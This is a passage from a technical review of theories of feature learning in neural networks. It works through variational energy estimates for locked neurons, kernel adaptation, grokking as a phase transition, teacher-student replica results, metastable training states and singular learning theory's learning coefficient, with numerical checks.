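In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues tested how the number of locked neurons depends on the width of the hidden layer, N. They fixed d = 40, P = 1,600 and κ = 0.25, and trained 300 networks at each width. They counted a neuron as locked if its overlap with w*·x was more than three prior standard deviations from zero. The average count rose linearly with √(N/d), from roughly 2 to 7 as √(N/d) went from 1 to 4.

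This is stronger evidence than the threshold, because symmetry does not predict how many neurons should align with the target. However, some of the count is due to chance. About 0.27% of Gaussian values lie more than three standard deviations from zero, which amounts to 0.1 neurons at N = 40 and 1.7 at N = 640. If the count includes both signs, a noticeable part of the rise at the largest widths may come from neurons that have not aligned.

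### Three layers

With two hidden layers of widths N₁ and N₂, more combinations are possible for the same cubic. In one, the first layer stays lazy and M₂ neurons of the second lock on to the linear function. A lazy layer preserves feature scales, so each locked neuron still adds d. The total is M₂d + N₂/M₂, which has a minimum of order √(N₂d).

In the other combination that Rubin and colleagues consider, M₁ first-layer neurons lock on to the linear function, at a cost of M₁d. The first layer's kernel can then produce the cubic for N₁/M₁. Every second-layer neuron leans slightly towards the cubic itself, with μ² = β/N₂, which adds N₁β/M₁ over the whole layer. The last term is a_y = N₂/β, and the total is

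M₁d + N₁β/M₁ + N₂/β.

The product of the three terms is N₁N₂d for any M₁ and β. Their sum is therefore smallest when the three terms are equal, which gives M₁ = (N₁N₂/d²)^(1/3) and an energy of order (N₁N₂d)^(1/3).

The propagation rules also allow a combination missing from the paper's table. If M₁ first-layer neurons align with the target and the second layer stays lazy, that layer passes on the cubic component at its new scale. The energy is then M₁d + N₁/M₁, and its minimum over M₁ is of order √(N₁d).

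| First layer, second layer | Lowest energy | With N₁ = d and N₂ = d² |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, lazy | d³ | d³ |
| Lazy, specialised | √(N₂d) | d^(3/2) |
| Specialised, weakly specialised | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | d^(4/3) |
| Specialised, lazy (not in their table) | √(N₁d) | d |

The last column shows how a gap in the list can change the predicted exponent. When both widths are proportional to d, as in the main experiment, all the feature-learning patterns give order d, so the gap doesn't change the exponent.

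According to the table's caption, the lazy pattern is favourable only for d > N₂⁵, but d and N₂ should be swapped. With d = 40 and N₂ = 2, the caption's condition holds, yet the lazy energy is 64,000 and specialising a single second-layer neuron lowers it to about 42. The main text correctly has specialisation favoured while N₂ grows more slowly than d⁵, but this compares only two patterns. Once the first layer can specialise too, lazy learning has the lowest energy only if both layers are wider than d⁵.

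Rubin and colleagues tested the scaling on erf networks with N₁ = N₂ = d, for d from 10 to 320, with κ = 0.125 and a prior variance scale of 0.25 in the hidden layers. They averaged over 30 networks at each setting and plotted alignment against P/d. The curves collapsed onto one another, and the rise became sharper at larger d. Over this 32-fold range of d, a threshold growing as d^(3/2) would have shifted the largest network's curve by a factor of 5.7 relative to the smallest. The collapse is good evidence that the threshold grows linearly with d. It can't identify the mechanism, because every feature-learning pattern gives the same exponent at these widths and the symmetry argument rules out a smaller one.

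To examine the mechanism, they fixed d = N₂ = 10, P = 400 and κ = 0.125, and widened the first layer, with 300 networks at each width. At first, the number of locked first-layer neurons grew as (N₁/d)^(1/3), as the theory predicts for the specialised and weakly specialised combination. Beyond some width, second-layer neurons locked on to the linear function instead, and the first layer returned towards its prior distribution. The theory predicts a switch in this direction because (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) grows with N₁, while √(N₂d) does not.

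The predicted change between patterns is at N₁ = √(N₂d), which is 10 here, but the cube-root growth continued past it. When N₂ = d, scale arguments alone would never predict the first of these two patterns, because it requires less than one locked neuron below N₁ = d and has the higher energy above N₁ = d. Its appearance in the trained networks must therefore depend on the constants that the method drops. The experiment confirms how each pattern behaves and the order in which they appear, but the energies did not predict which one would occur at a given width.

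### Convolutional networks

For a convolutional network, Rubin and colleagues divide d inputs into N_w separate patches of S inputs each, so d = N_wS. N neurons act on every patch, with separate output weights for each patch. The target sums the linear function w*·x_i over the patches.

The lazy energy is of order d, as for a fully connected network. Each of the M neurons locked on to w* now adds only S to the energy, because it has S input weights. The total, MS + N_wN/M, has a minimum of order √(NN_wS), or √(Nd). Amplified variance gives ND + d/D, which has the same minimum. When N, N_w and S grow in proportion to each other, N is of order √d, so P* scales as d^(3/4). When N, N_w and S are all 30, the estimates are 900 for lazy learning and 164 for either form of feature learning.

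The prediction is tested here against earlier theory. Ringel and colleagues had already derived the d^(3/4) scaling, compared with d for the lazy network, from a more detailed mean-field calculation.

The agreement does not hold for every network with the same energy. A fully connected network with √d hidden neurons and a linear target also has an energy of √(Nd) under amplified variance, so the estimate is again d^(3/4), but by the symmetry argument the network needs order d examples. The prior bound is still correct but loose, because the lowest-energy random networks with A = 1 have large output weights, which give a large output in irrelevant directions. For d = 900 and N = 30, that output has a variance of about 5.5, compared with a target of size 1. In the convolutional network, there are only S directions to search, and the output weights stay near their usual size.

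### Softmax attention

The attention layer that Rubin and colleagues study takes a sequence of L tokens, each a vector x^a of d numbers. It has H heads and the output

f(X) = (1/√L) Σ_h Σ_{a,b} s_ab (w_h·x^b),

where s_ab is the weight that position a gives to position b in head h. It is proportional to exp(x^a·A_h x^b), and the weights for each a sum to 1. The target adds up x₁^a x₂^b x₃^b over all pairs of positions and divides by a constant. To produce it, a head can use the entry A₁₂ of its attention matrix to match coordinate 1 of one token with coordinate 2 of another, and w₃ to read out coordinate 3.

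In a random network A₁₂ is of order 1/d and w₃ of order 1/√(dH). For small A, a head's overlap with the target is of order A₁₂w₃/√L. Summing the squares over H heads gives the alignment a variance of order 1/(Ld³), so the lazy energy is Ld³. If one head raises A₁₂ to M/d, the extra weight decay is M² and the energy becomes

M² + HLd³/M².

Its minimum is of order √(HLd³). For d = 8, H = 2 and L = 180 the two energies are about 92,000 and 430. Specialisation is lower whenever H is below Ld³. (The paper gives the condition as H below √(Ld³), which is stricter than its own formulas require.)

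The experiments used two heads, κ = 0.1, d = 8 and 16, and between 350 and 1,000 training sequences, with context lengths up to 720. The alignment curves for both dimensions fell close to a single curve when plotted against P/√(Ld³), and this curve reached about 0.8. Rubin and colleagues conclude that alignment becomes appreciable at a scale of √(Ld³).

The evidence for the predicted dependence on context length is much better than for the dependence on the dimension d, which took only two values. If the true dependence on d were linear or quadratic instead of d^(3/2), the two sets of curves would separate by a factor of only 1.4. The number of heads did not vary, so the predicted square-root dependence on it is untested.

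The derivation also uses an approximation outside its range. The formula for the overlap comes from an expansion in small A, but with the best M, A₁₂ is (HL/d)^(1/4), which is about 2.6 for the example above and larger for longer contexts. The scaling may still hold for reasons outside the calculation, or the trained networks may use a smaller entry and rely on more weights.

### Parity with ReLU neurons

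A classification task shows what happens when two patterns tie. Each input has d values of ±1 with added Gaussian noise, and the class is the sign of x₁x₂. Since 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂², a two-layer network can compute the product from squares of a few linear features.

The energy is d² for lazy learning, (Nd)^(2/3) for amplified variance and, as before, √(Nd) for M neurons of unit strength. Because ReLU is unbounded, a single neuron can also grow to a strength μ. Its energy, dμ² + N/μ², reaches the same minimum of √(Nd) at μ = (N/d)^(1/4). The energy depends only on Mμ², so the method cannot predict whether the network will learn many modest neurons or one strong one.

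In the networks that Rubin and colleagues trained with cross-entropy loss, a few strong neurons emerged for each relevant direction, and their strength depended on width as predicted. A finer calculation suggests why so few emerged. With standard Gaussian inputs, the overlap of a ReLU neuron with x₁x₂ is w₁w₂/(√(2π)|w|). If w₁ = w₂, the two weights have a combined squared length u, and the squared length of the other weights stays near 1, then the squared overlap is proportional to u²/(1 + u). If M neurons share a total squared weight T equally, their summed squared overlap is proportional to T²/(M + T), which is largest for M = 1. At T = 1, it is 50% larger for one neuron than for two. This effect is absent from the scale argument, which leaves the other weights out of the overlap.

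Another research group found a similar pattern on a harder parity task. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* reports Langevin training of a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons and 35 inputs, where the target is the product of four of the inputs. After learning began, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than their other weights. A theory that assumes every neuron is drawn from one shared distribution roughly predicted when learning would begin, but it predicted much slower improvement afterwards than the network showed, because it spreads the change too evenly across the layer.

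### Mean-field scaling

All the estimates so far give the output weights a prior variance of 1/N. Mean-field scaling makes this variance smaller by another factor of N. Ringel and colleagues motivate it through the first correction to the wide-network prediction. For a linear network, the correction is proportional to

(1/N) Σ y_k² λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P)²,

where λ_k are the kernel's eigenvalues and y_k the target's coefficients. If both the eigenvalues and the ridge shrink by a factor of N, the sum grows by N and cancels the 1/N in front. The effects of feature learning then no longer fade as the network widens.

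The smaller output variance multiplies a_y by N in the variational energy. This changes the estimates for the cubic target in a two-layer network as follows.

| Pattern | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling | Mean-field, N = d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | d³ | Nd³ | 2,560,000 |
| Amplified variance | (Nd)^(3/4) | Nd^(3/4) | 636 |
| Specialisation | √(Nd) | N√d | 253 |

The best number of locked neurons is now N/√d, which is of order √d when N is proportional to d. Every energy in the mean-field column is proportional to N, so specialisation keeps its advantage at any width and the crossover to lazy learning at N = d⁵ disappears. At a fixed ridge, though, when N is proportional to d, the threshold is d^(3/2), compared with d under standard scaling. Rubin and colleagues conclude that standard scaling needs fewer examples in this setting.

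That conclusion depends on holding the ridge fixed. If κ also shrinks by a factor of N, as in Ringel and colleagues' argument, P* is proportional to κẼ and the estimate falls to √d, but the symmetry argument shows that no fully connected network can learn this target from so few examples. Rubin and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which networks fit the training set without aligning with the target elsewhere, and propose adding such patterns to the list.

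### Limits of the pattern list

Rubin and colleagues chose the patterns using prior knowledge of how small networks learn. They restrict the list to mechanisms that other researchers have studied, mention that they had also seen the specialised attention head in experiments, and add the strong single neuron only for ReLU. The exponents for neuron counts and strengths are still predictions, because knowing that some neurons specialise is not enough to tell how many do. But the tests do not show that researchers could choose the right patterns for an unfamiliar architecture, and a relevant one is easy to leave out, as the combination missing from the three-layer table shows.

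The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks. The inputs are Gaussian numbers or noisy bits, and the targets depend on one to three known directions. The fully connected regression networks have input dimensions of at most 320. The relevant features are obvious in advance for such data, but for photographs or text an analyst would have to guess them before estimating any energy.

Rubin and colleagues describe further limitations of their method. Its propagation rules do not yet cover general convolutional networks or transformers. It treats features one at a time, whereas real networks may represent many features with overlapping sets of neurons. It also describes equilibrium but not the training process, and Bayesian sampling can take a long time to converge, so the pattern with the lowest energy may not be the one that appears early in training.

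## Checks against fuller theories of the posterior

The variational heuristic compares a short list of patterns and drops constants of order one. Other theories calculate the posterior itself for large networks, so we can use them to check the heuristic's thresholds and exponents.

### A free energy for the kernel

With the hidden weights fixed, the output weights are Gaussian and the integral over them has a closed form. It depends on the hidden weights only through the kernel of the last hidden layer. Suppose a layer of N neurons has a kernel near K with prior probability exp(−N·J(K)). The free energy of networks with that kernel is then

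F(K) = ½ yᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹y + ½ log det(K + κI) + N·J(K).

The first two terms are the Gaussian free energy of the data, and the third penalises moving the kernel away from its prior value. The large-deviation posterior had the same structure without the log-determinant, which drops out when the number of examples, P, is fixed. The log-determinant remains here because P grows with the network.

If F has a sharp minimum, the posterior concentrates there, and setting the derivative of F to zero gives equations for K. The kernel and the prediction errors depend on each other, so a numerical solver starts from the prior kernel, computes the errors, updates the kernel and repeats until neither changes. The result accounts for the training data and the errors outside the target direction, both of which the energy of alignment leaves out. It approximates the free energy but does not bound it, and its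 accuracy depends on how sharply the kernel concentrates.

### One number per layer

In a deep network with linear neurons, learning affects the output through one number per layer. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this case in the limit where width, input dimension and sample size grow in proportion. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output layer, and called the method kernel renormalisation.

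One hidden layer has a shorter derivation. Fix the output weights aᵢ, and let u = Σ aᵢ². The output is then a Gaussian process with kernel uK₀, where K₀ is the input kernel. Under the prior u is close to 1, and moving it costs (N/2)(u − 1 − log u), the same cost as for the variance of a linear network in the large-deviation calculation. As κ → 0, the free energy is

F(u) = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/2u + ½ log det(uK₀) + (N/2)(u − 1 − log u).

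Let r = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/P, which is about 1 if the targets look like draws from the wide-network prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − u = (P/N)(1 − r/u).

For L hidden layers of equal width, uᴸ replaces u on the right-hand side. With one hidden layer, more data per neuron moves u from its prior value of 1 towards r. For example, when r = 4, u is 1.23 at P/N = 0.1, 2 at P/N = 1, and 3.26 at P/N = 10.

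At zero ridge, the factor u cancels between K and K⁻¹, so the average prediction does not change, but its variance is multiplied by uᴸ. With unit prior variances, the test error should therefore fall with width if r > 1 and rise with width if r < 1. Li and Sompolinsky sampled networks in both regimes, and the errors, variances and values of u followed the theoretical curves. A heuristic extension to ReLU also worked for networks of modest depth that were not too narrow.

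Rescaling the kernel agrees with the variational heuristic for linear targets, where feature learning changes only the constant in the threshold. But rescaling cannot explain how a network learns the cubic target from order d examples. Multiplying the kernel by u has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge by u. Even if u were infinite, the unlearned part of the kernel's variance would still act as an effective ridge of order one, and the cubic would still need order d³ examples. A lower exponent requires adaptation, in which the kernel changes more in some directions than in others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats the difference between rescaling and adaptation as one of the main divisions among theories of feature learning.

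### Kernels that change in particular directions

Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, let the covariance of each layer's pre-activations adapt to the data, while keeping the pre-activations Gaussian. If the layer below supplies covariance Q and the layer adopts K, the cost per neuron is the divergence between the two Gaussians:

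J(K) = ½[Tr(Q⁻¹K) − log det(Q⁻¹K) − P].

When the last hidden layer is linear, setting the derivative of F to zero gives

K⁻¹ = Q⁻¹ − (1/N)[δδᵀ − (K + κI)⁻¹], with δ = (y − f̄)/κ,

where f̄ is the average output on the training inputs. Subtracting δδᵀ from the inverse covariance increases the variance of the signals in the direction of the remaining error. This is the amplified-variance pattern, with its size now calculated and its logarithm retained.

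The equations become simple enough for hand calculation in a two-layer convolutional network with N neurons, non-overlapping patches and a linear target. Let λ be the target's eigenvalue in the wide-network kernel, and D the factor by which the neurons' weight variance grows along the target direction. If the ridge is large enough to average out the randomness of the training set,

A = P/(P + κ/(Dλ)) and D = 1/(1 − χ), with χ = (1 − A)²P²λ/(κ²N).

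The first equation is the lazy formula with an amplified eigenvalue. In the second, the amplification depends on the error that remains.

Take λ = 1/d and N much smaller than d. Alignment then stays small until χ approaches 1, which happens at P = κ√(Nd). Beyond that point it rises as

A ≈ 1 − κ√(Nd)/P.

The variational heuristic also gave √(Nd), so the two methods agree on the exponent of ¾ when N grows as √d. Their estimates are fairly close at finite size. For 30 neurons and 30 patches of 30 inputs, with κ = 1, the equations give an alignment of one half at 274 examples, with D = 3.3. The heuristic gave 164 examples and D = 5.5, and the lazy estimate was 900 examples.

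Seroussi and colleagues trained such networks on up to 1,600 examples, with inputs made of 20 patches of 64 numbers. The predictions matched the networks' errors well, even where the root-mean-square test error was about half that of the wide-network limit. This match depended on solving the equations self-consistently. Calculating χ from the lazy network's error instead gives 633/N at 1,600 examples, so a network with 320 neurons would have a negative weight variance. In the full equations, the error falls as D grows, which keeps χ below 1.

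The Gaussian assumption also held up fairly well in a five-layer convolutional network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs. Most projections of the pre-activations were close to Gaussian, though the leading direction in the first two layers was not. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) derives a similar adaptation from the interplay between the network's response and an error signal passed backwards through its layers. It also reports that shrinking only the output scale strengthens adaptation in every layer, because this leaves a larger error signal.

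### A sudden change in some of the neurons

A Gaussian centred on zero cannot describe a layer in which a few neurons lock on to the target while the rest stay near their prior. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, therefore allowed a mixture of Gaussians. They studied an erf network with the target

y = z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), with z = w*·x.

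They used mean-field scaling, with a prior variance of s/N² for the output weights and 1/(2d) for the input weights. A neuron with weight β along w* then has, up to a constant, the negative log probability

S(β) = dβ² − (sP²/2κ²N²) ⟨erf(w·x), y − f̄⟩².

The first term is the prior, and the second favours neurons whose output overlaps with the remaining error. With few examples, the only minimum that matters is at β = 0. As P grows, two further minima near β = ±1 deepen until they match the central one. There is then a first-order phase transition, in which some neurons jump to the new minima rather than moving there gradually.

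At first, only some of the layer's neurons undergo the transition. As they align with w*, the remaining error shrinks, and so does the advantage of aligning. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of conditions, with neurons in each, much as water droplets and vapour coexist during condensation. With still more data, the remaining neurons leave the central minimum.

The theory puts the transition at sP²/(κ²dN²) ≈ 30.2, which corresponds to a ridge of κ = 0.18 for P = 3,000, N = 700, d = 150 and s = 8. The experimenters trained 200 networks at each of several scales. As the scale increased, a sharp transition in the cubic component developed near that ridge. A wide-network kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic component.

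Solving the condition for P gives

P ≈ 1.94 κN√d

at s = 8, which has the same dependence on ridge, width and dimension as the variational estimate for specialisation under mean-field scaling. The target is easier than the pure cubic, however. Its linear and cubic parts have opposite signs, as do the linear and cubic parts of a locked erf neuron's output, so the other neurons have less to cancel.

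Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel interpret grokking as a transition of this kind. In a second model, which learns addition modulo 401, they calculate that the two kinds of neuron coexist between κ = 0.227 and κ = 0.175, and that the error along the target falls by 30% over this range. Their control parameters are data, noise and width, whereas grokking usually refers to a delay during training. They also replace sums over training examples with averages over the input distribution, which removes the gap between training and test error from the theory. In their experiments on finite datasets, the same feature learning occurred alongside such a gap. Their work is good evidence for a first-order transition in the equilibrium state, but they do not calculate how long a network would take to undergo it.

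### Selecting input coordinates

For parity targets, Göring and colleagues attribute the advantage over fixed kernels to how the network selects input coordinates. All neurons receive the same error signal, but those that already have larger weights on the relevant inputs gain more from it. As these neurons learn, the error left for the others shrinks, and weight decay then keeps the others' weights near their starting size.

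*A simple mean field model of feature learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports parity experiments in which this separation was absent with 100 examples and clear with 1,000. The group's basic theory did not reproduce the separation, so it predicted slower improvement after learning began than the experiments showed.

The improved theory gives each input coordinate an adjustable prior variance, a technique called automatic relevance determination. With a fixed variance of 1/d, a weight of size 1 lowers the log probability by d/2. If the variance on that coordinate can grow to 1, the reduction is only ½. With this change, the predicted learning curves agreed quantitatively with Langevin training over a range of sample sizes and noise levels.

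Göring and colleagues prove that the transition in the improved theory depends on the number of relevant inputs, k, and not on d. Such a threshold cannot be the number of examples the actual network needs, because the network's Gaussian prior has no preferred axes and, as with the cubic target, far fewer than d examples cannot single out the relevant directions. The theory breaks this symmetry by giving each coordinate its own adjustable variance. A threshold independent of d could still describe the noise level at which learning begins when data are plentiful, and the earlier paper proves a transition in the noise level.

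### Codes within a layer

A kernel does not determine how neurons divide up a task, because it can be the same up to a constant factor whether one neuron or half the layer responds to each class. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) instead calculates the posterior of single neurons, for networks with very small output weights and a vanishing ridge.

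They tested the theory on three classes randomly assigned to mutually orthogonal inputs. The nonlinear networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and learned 500 inputs, while the linear ones had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned 200 inputs. The result depended on the activation function:

- In linear networks, every neuron responded to all classes with varying strength.
- In networks with an S-shaped activation, large groups of neurons shared the same response. There were four such groups, one for each pair of classes and a small one for all three classes together.
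- In ReLU networks, three neurons did the task, one for each class, and the other 497 carried little information about it.

The predicted distributions of output weights matched the sampled ones, including the position of the three outlying neurons.

The variational heuristic gives the same scales. Here the output weights have an effective prior variance of 1/(N²P). Locking a neuron on to a class adds about P to the energy, because its signal must take a set value on each of P orthogonal inputs. With M locked neurons the total is

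PM + N²P/M,

which is smallest at M = N, so much of the layer should take part. This agrees with the large groups in the S-shaped case. For ReLU, the energy depends only on the summed squared strength of the locked neurons, which should be about N. A few neurons of strength √N can supply this, and that is the strength van Meegen and Sompolinsky found. As in the parity task, the heuristic predicts the total but cannot tell whether many neurons or a few will supply it.

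Strong features did not always improve predictions. In the linear networks, the average prediction was the same as a lazy network's, and the error fell only because the predictions varied less. With 100 training images from three CIFAR-10 classes, the networks with S-shaped activation functions formed clear codes on the training images but not on the test images, where the error was high.

### As many examples as weights

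The targets so far depend on a few directions or classes. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, studied targets produced by a random teacher network whose width is proportional to d. The trained network has the same architecture as the teacher and the correct prior and noise level. The number of examples grows as d², in proportion to the number of weights.

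A replica calculation of the average log evidence shows two phases. Below a critical number of examples, the network learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without identifying its individual neurons. Above it, hidden neurons begin to align with particular teacher neurons, starting with those that have the largest output weights. In deeper networks, the later layers need more data to specialise.

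The theory was tested on a network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, whose posterior was sampled by Monte Carlo simulation. The sampled errors agreed with the theory's optimal learning curve. A model with 33,750 fixed random features, about three times the number of weights in the network, did worse.

The variational heuristic treats one feature at a time, but its penalty of about d per locked neuron suggests a total of order Nd for copying all N teacher neurons. When N is proportional to d, this total is of order d², as in the replica theory. The agreement is weaker evidence than the match for the convolutional network, because counting the teacher's weights also gives order d². The heuristic does not describe the order in which the neurons specialise.

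### Two minima at once

Free energies show which state the posterior favours, but not how long training takes to reach it. If two minima coexist, a network that starts in the higher one must pass through improbable weights to reach the lower one. Under Langevin dynamics, the waiting time grows roughly as the exponential of the barrier between them. A state is called metastable if it persists in this way even though another has lower free energy.

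The pure cubic target gives an example. Before the network has any alignment, the free energy of one neuron with weight β along the target direction is approximately

dβ²/2 − P²g(β)²/2κ²N,

where g is the neuron's overlap with the cubic. For small β, g² grows only as β⁶, so β = 0 remains a local minimum however large P is. With N = d = 40, P = 1,600 and κ = 1, as in the experiment on the cubic target, the barrier is at β = 0.30 and is only 1.2 units high. Neurons cross it easily, which helps to explain why those networks reached the predicted equilibrium.

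If N and P grow in proportion to d, so does the barrier. At d = 1,000 it is about 30, and the waiting time increases by a factor of roughly 10¹³. More data lowers the barrier approximately as d²/P, so keeping it low requires order d² examples, although aligned networks already dominate the posterior at order d. The constants are rough because the estimate assumes that one neuron moves at a time and that the length of its other weights is fixed. It still suggests that the linear scaling seen up to d = 80 may not continue in much larger networks with limited training time.

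Barbier and colleagues observed such trapping directly. Their sampler reached the optimal error when started close to the teacher's weights, which confirms the value of the optimum but not that training can find it. From uninformed starting points, several algorithms stayed in unspecialised states for some targets, particularly those with discrete output weights. Barbier and colleagues argue that the time to specialise grows as exp(cd) for many targets, where c is a positive constant below 1. Other solutions of their equations, with a higher free energy, accurately predicted the errors of the trapped networks.

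Some barriers do not affect the predictions. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, each neuron kept its code throughout sampling. Swapping two neurons' codes and output weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a sampler confined to one assignment of codes to neurons can still give the correct average prediction. Trapping matters for generalisation when the separated states compute different functions, as the specialised and unspecialised networks do.

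## Free energy with very large samples: singular learning theory

The theories in the previous section let the network grow with the dataset. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, instead keeps the network fixed while the number of examples, n (P in earlier sections), goes to infinity. In this limit, the free energy depends mainly on the lowest achievable loss and on a learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the kernel eigenvalues), which measures how fast the volume of good solutions shrinks as the required accuracy rises.

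### Why parameter counts mislead

Classical statistics assumes that every setting of the weights gives a different function and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The settings whose loss is within c of the minimum then fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √c. For d weights, the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to c^(d/2).

Neural networks violate both assumptions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the excess loss is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the settings with excess loss below c form a strip whose width is proportional to √c. The volume therefore scales with exponent ½, whereas counting parameters gives 1. At c = 10⁻⁶, the volume is of order 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁶.

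Some of this redundancy comes from the architecture. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet calls such generic symmetries "boring" because they alone would not make the theory worth having. Other redundancy depends on the target. A linear network with two 100 × 100 weight matrices has 20,000 weights, so counting parameters gives an exponent of 10,000. Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives a λ of 5,000 if the target has full rank and 3,750 if the target is zero. A network with ten such matrices has five times as many weights, but its λ for a zero target is only 2,750.

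### From volume to free energy

Let L(w) be the expected loss per example (the negative log-likelihood), L₀ its lowest value, and G(c) the prior probability that the loss is within c of L₀. If the training loss equalled the expected loss exactly, the evidence would be

Z = exp(−nL₀) ∫ exp(−nc) dG(c).

This is the one-dimensional form of the evidence that Yallup uses. Suppose G(c) = C·c^λ for small c. Integrating by parts and substituting t = nc gives Z ≈ C·Γ(λ + 1)·exp(−nL₀)·n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, so

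−log Z ≈ nL₀ + λ log n + constant.

The exponential suppresses any setting whose excess loss is much greater than 1/n. The remaining settings contribute roughly the prior volume at c = 1/n, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

Watanabe proved that the volume can also contain a logarithm: G(c) ≈ C·c^λ·(log 1/c)^(m−1), where the positive integer m is the multiplicity. The same calculation then gives

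−log Z = nL₀ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Real training losses fluctuate around the expected loss. Watanabe's theorem accounts for this by replacing L₀ with the training loss at the best weights, and the remainder stays bounded in probability. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions: the weights must lie in a bounded region, the log-likelihood must be an analytic function of them, and its variance near the optimum must be controlled. The third holds automatically if some network reproduces the data distribution exactly. ReLU fails the second as stated because it has a kink, but the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary.

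Finding λ requires coordinates u in which the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)···, and the volume element is proportional to u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)···. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. Such coordinates always exist, but nobody has a practical way to find them for a general network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks and notes that an earlier formula can be far from the known values.

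### Two losses with two parameters

As an example, we can compare the losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂² under a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The first is regular. The second is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the network f(x) = w₁w₂x when the target is zero, and every point on either axis has zero loss.

For the regular loss, the good settings form a disc of radius √c, so G(c) = πc/4, λ = 1 and m = 1. For the singular loss, they form a cross around the axes, with

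G(c) = √c·(1 + ½ log(1/c)).

Here λ = ½ and m = 2, and the logarithm comes from the point where the axes meet. At c = 10⁻⁴, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%.

Both integrals have closed forms, apart from exponentially small terms. The regular free energy is log n + 0.24, and the singular one is ½ log n − log(½ log n + 0.98) + 0.12.

| n | Regular | Singular | ½ log n alone | ½ log n − log log n + 0.81 |
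|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.23 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 9.45 | 3.01 | 4.61 | 3.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.06 | 4.96 | 6.91 | 5.10 |

The leading term alone becomes less accurate as n grows. Adding the log log n correction and the constant makes the formula converge, but slowly. The slope of the singular free energy against log n should approach ½, but it is only 0.41 at n = 10,000 and 0.44 at n = 1,000,000. It doesn't come within 1% of ½ until about n = 10⁸⁶.

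### From a simple solution to an accurate one

Restricting the evidence integral to the neighbourhood of one minimum gives a local free energy, with its own loss and its own local learning coefficient. The minimum must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. If one solution is simple and another accurate, the accurate one has the lower free energy once

n × (difference in loss) > (difference in λ) × log n,

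ignoring constants. Suppose the accurate solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example, but its λ is 150 instead of 50. The posterior then favours the simple solution up to n ≈ 117,000 and the accurate one beyond that. In the earlier comparison of two sets of networks, each set had a fixed prior volume. Here the volume that counts as a good fit shrinks as data accumulate, and it shrinks faster around the accurate solution. This delays the switch but cannot prevent it, because n outgrows log n.

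The constants can greatly change the number of examples at which the switch occurs. If they add 500 to the accurate solution's free energy, the switch occurs at about 170,000 examples. A difference of that size can easily arise in a large network, because multiplying the curvature of a quadratic basin by e in 1,000 directions adds exactly 500.

Lau and colleagues describe a related pattern in the toy model of superposition mentioned earlier. During training, the loss fell in steps while the learning coefficient rose in steps. This resembles a series of moves from simple solutions to accurate ones, although training time is not the same as sample size.

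"Simple" here means only that a solution is easy for a particular model to reach. Lau and colleagues give the example f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = ½ and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so with enough data, this model's prior assigns far more volume to solutions close to the lookup table than to those close to the identity.

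### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The derivative of the free energy, −log Z, with respect to log n is n times the average loss over the posterior. If the loss is measured relative to its minimum, this derivative approaches λ as n grows. For a quadratic loss, each constrained direction contributes ½ to λ, just as it contributes half a unit of thermal energy in physics. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) develops this analogy by treating sample size as inverse temperature, and defines a learning capacity that corresponds to heat capacity.

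Lau and colleagues turn the slope into an estimator for trained networks. Starting from trained weights w*, they run Langevin dynamics on small batches of data, with a Gaussian pull of strength γ that keeps the weights near w*. They multiply the average loss by n/log n instead of n, a choice that follows Watanabe. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*).

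With this weighting, the excess loss averages λ·log n/n, so n times the average loss reproduces the first two terms of the free energy. But the smaller weight moves the sampler further from the large-sample limit. For the loss w₁²w₂² and a million examples, the weighting is equivalent to using about 72,000 examples, and even perfect sampling of the square would give an estimate of 0.42 for λ instead of 0.5.

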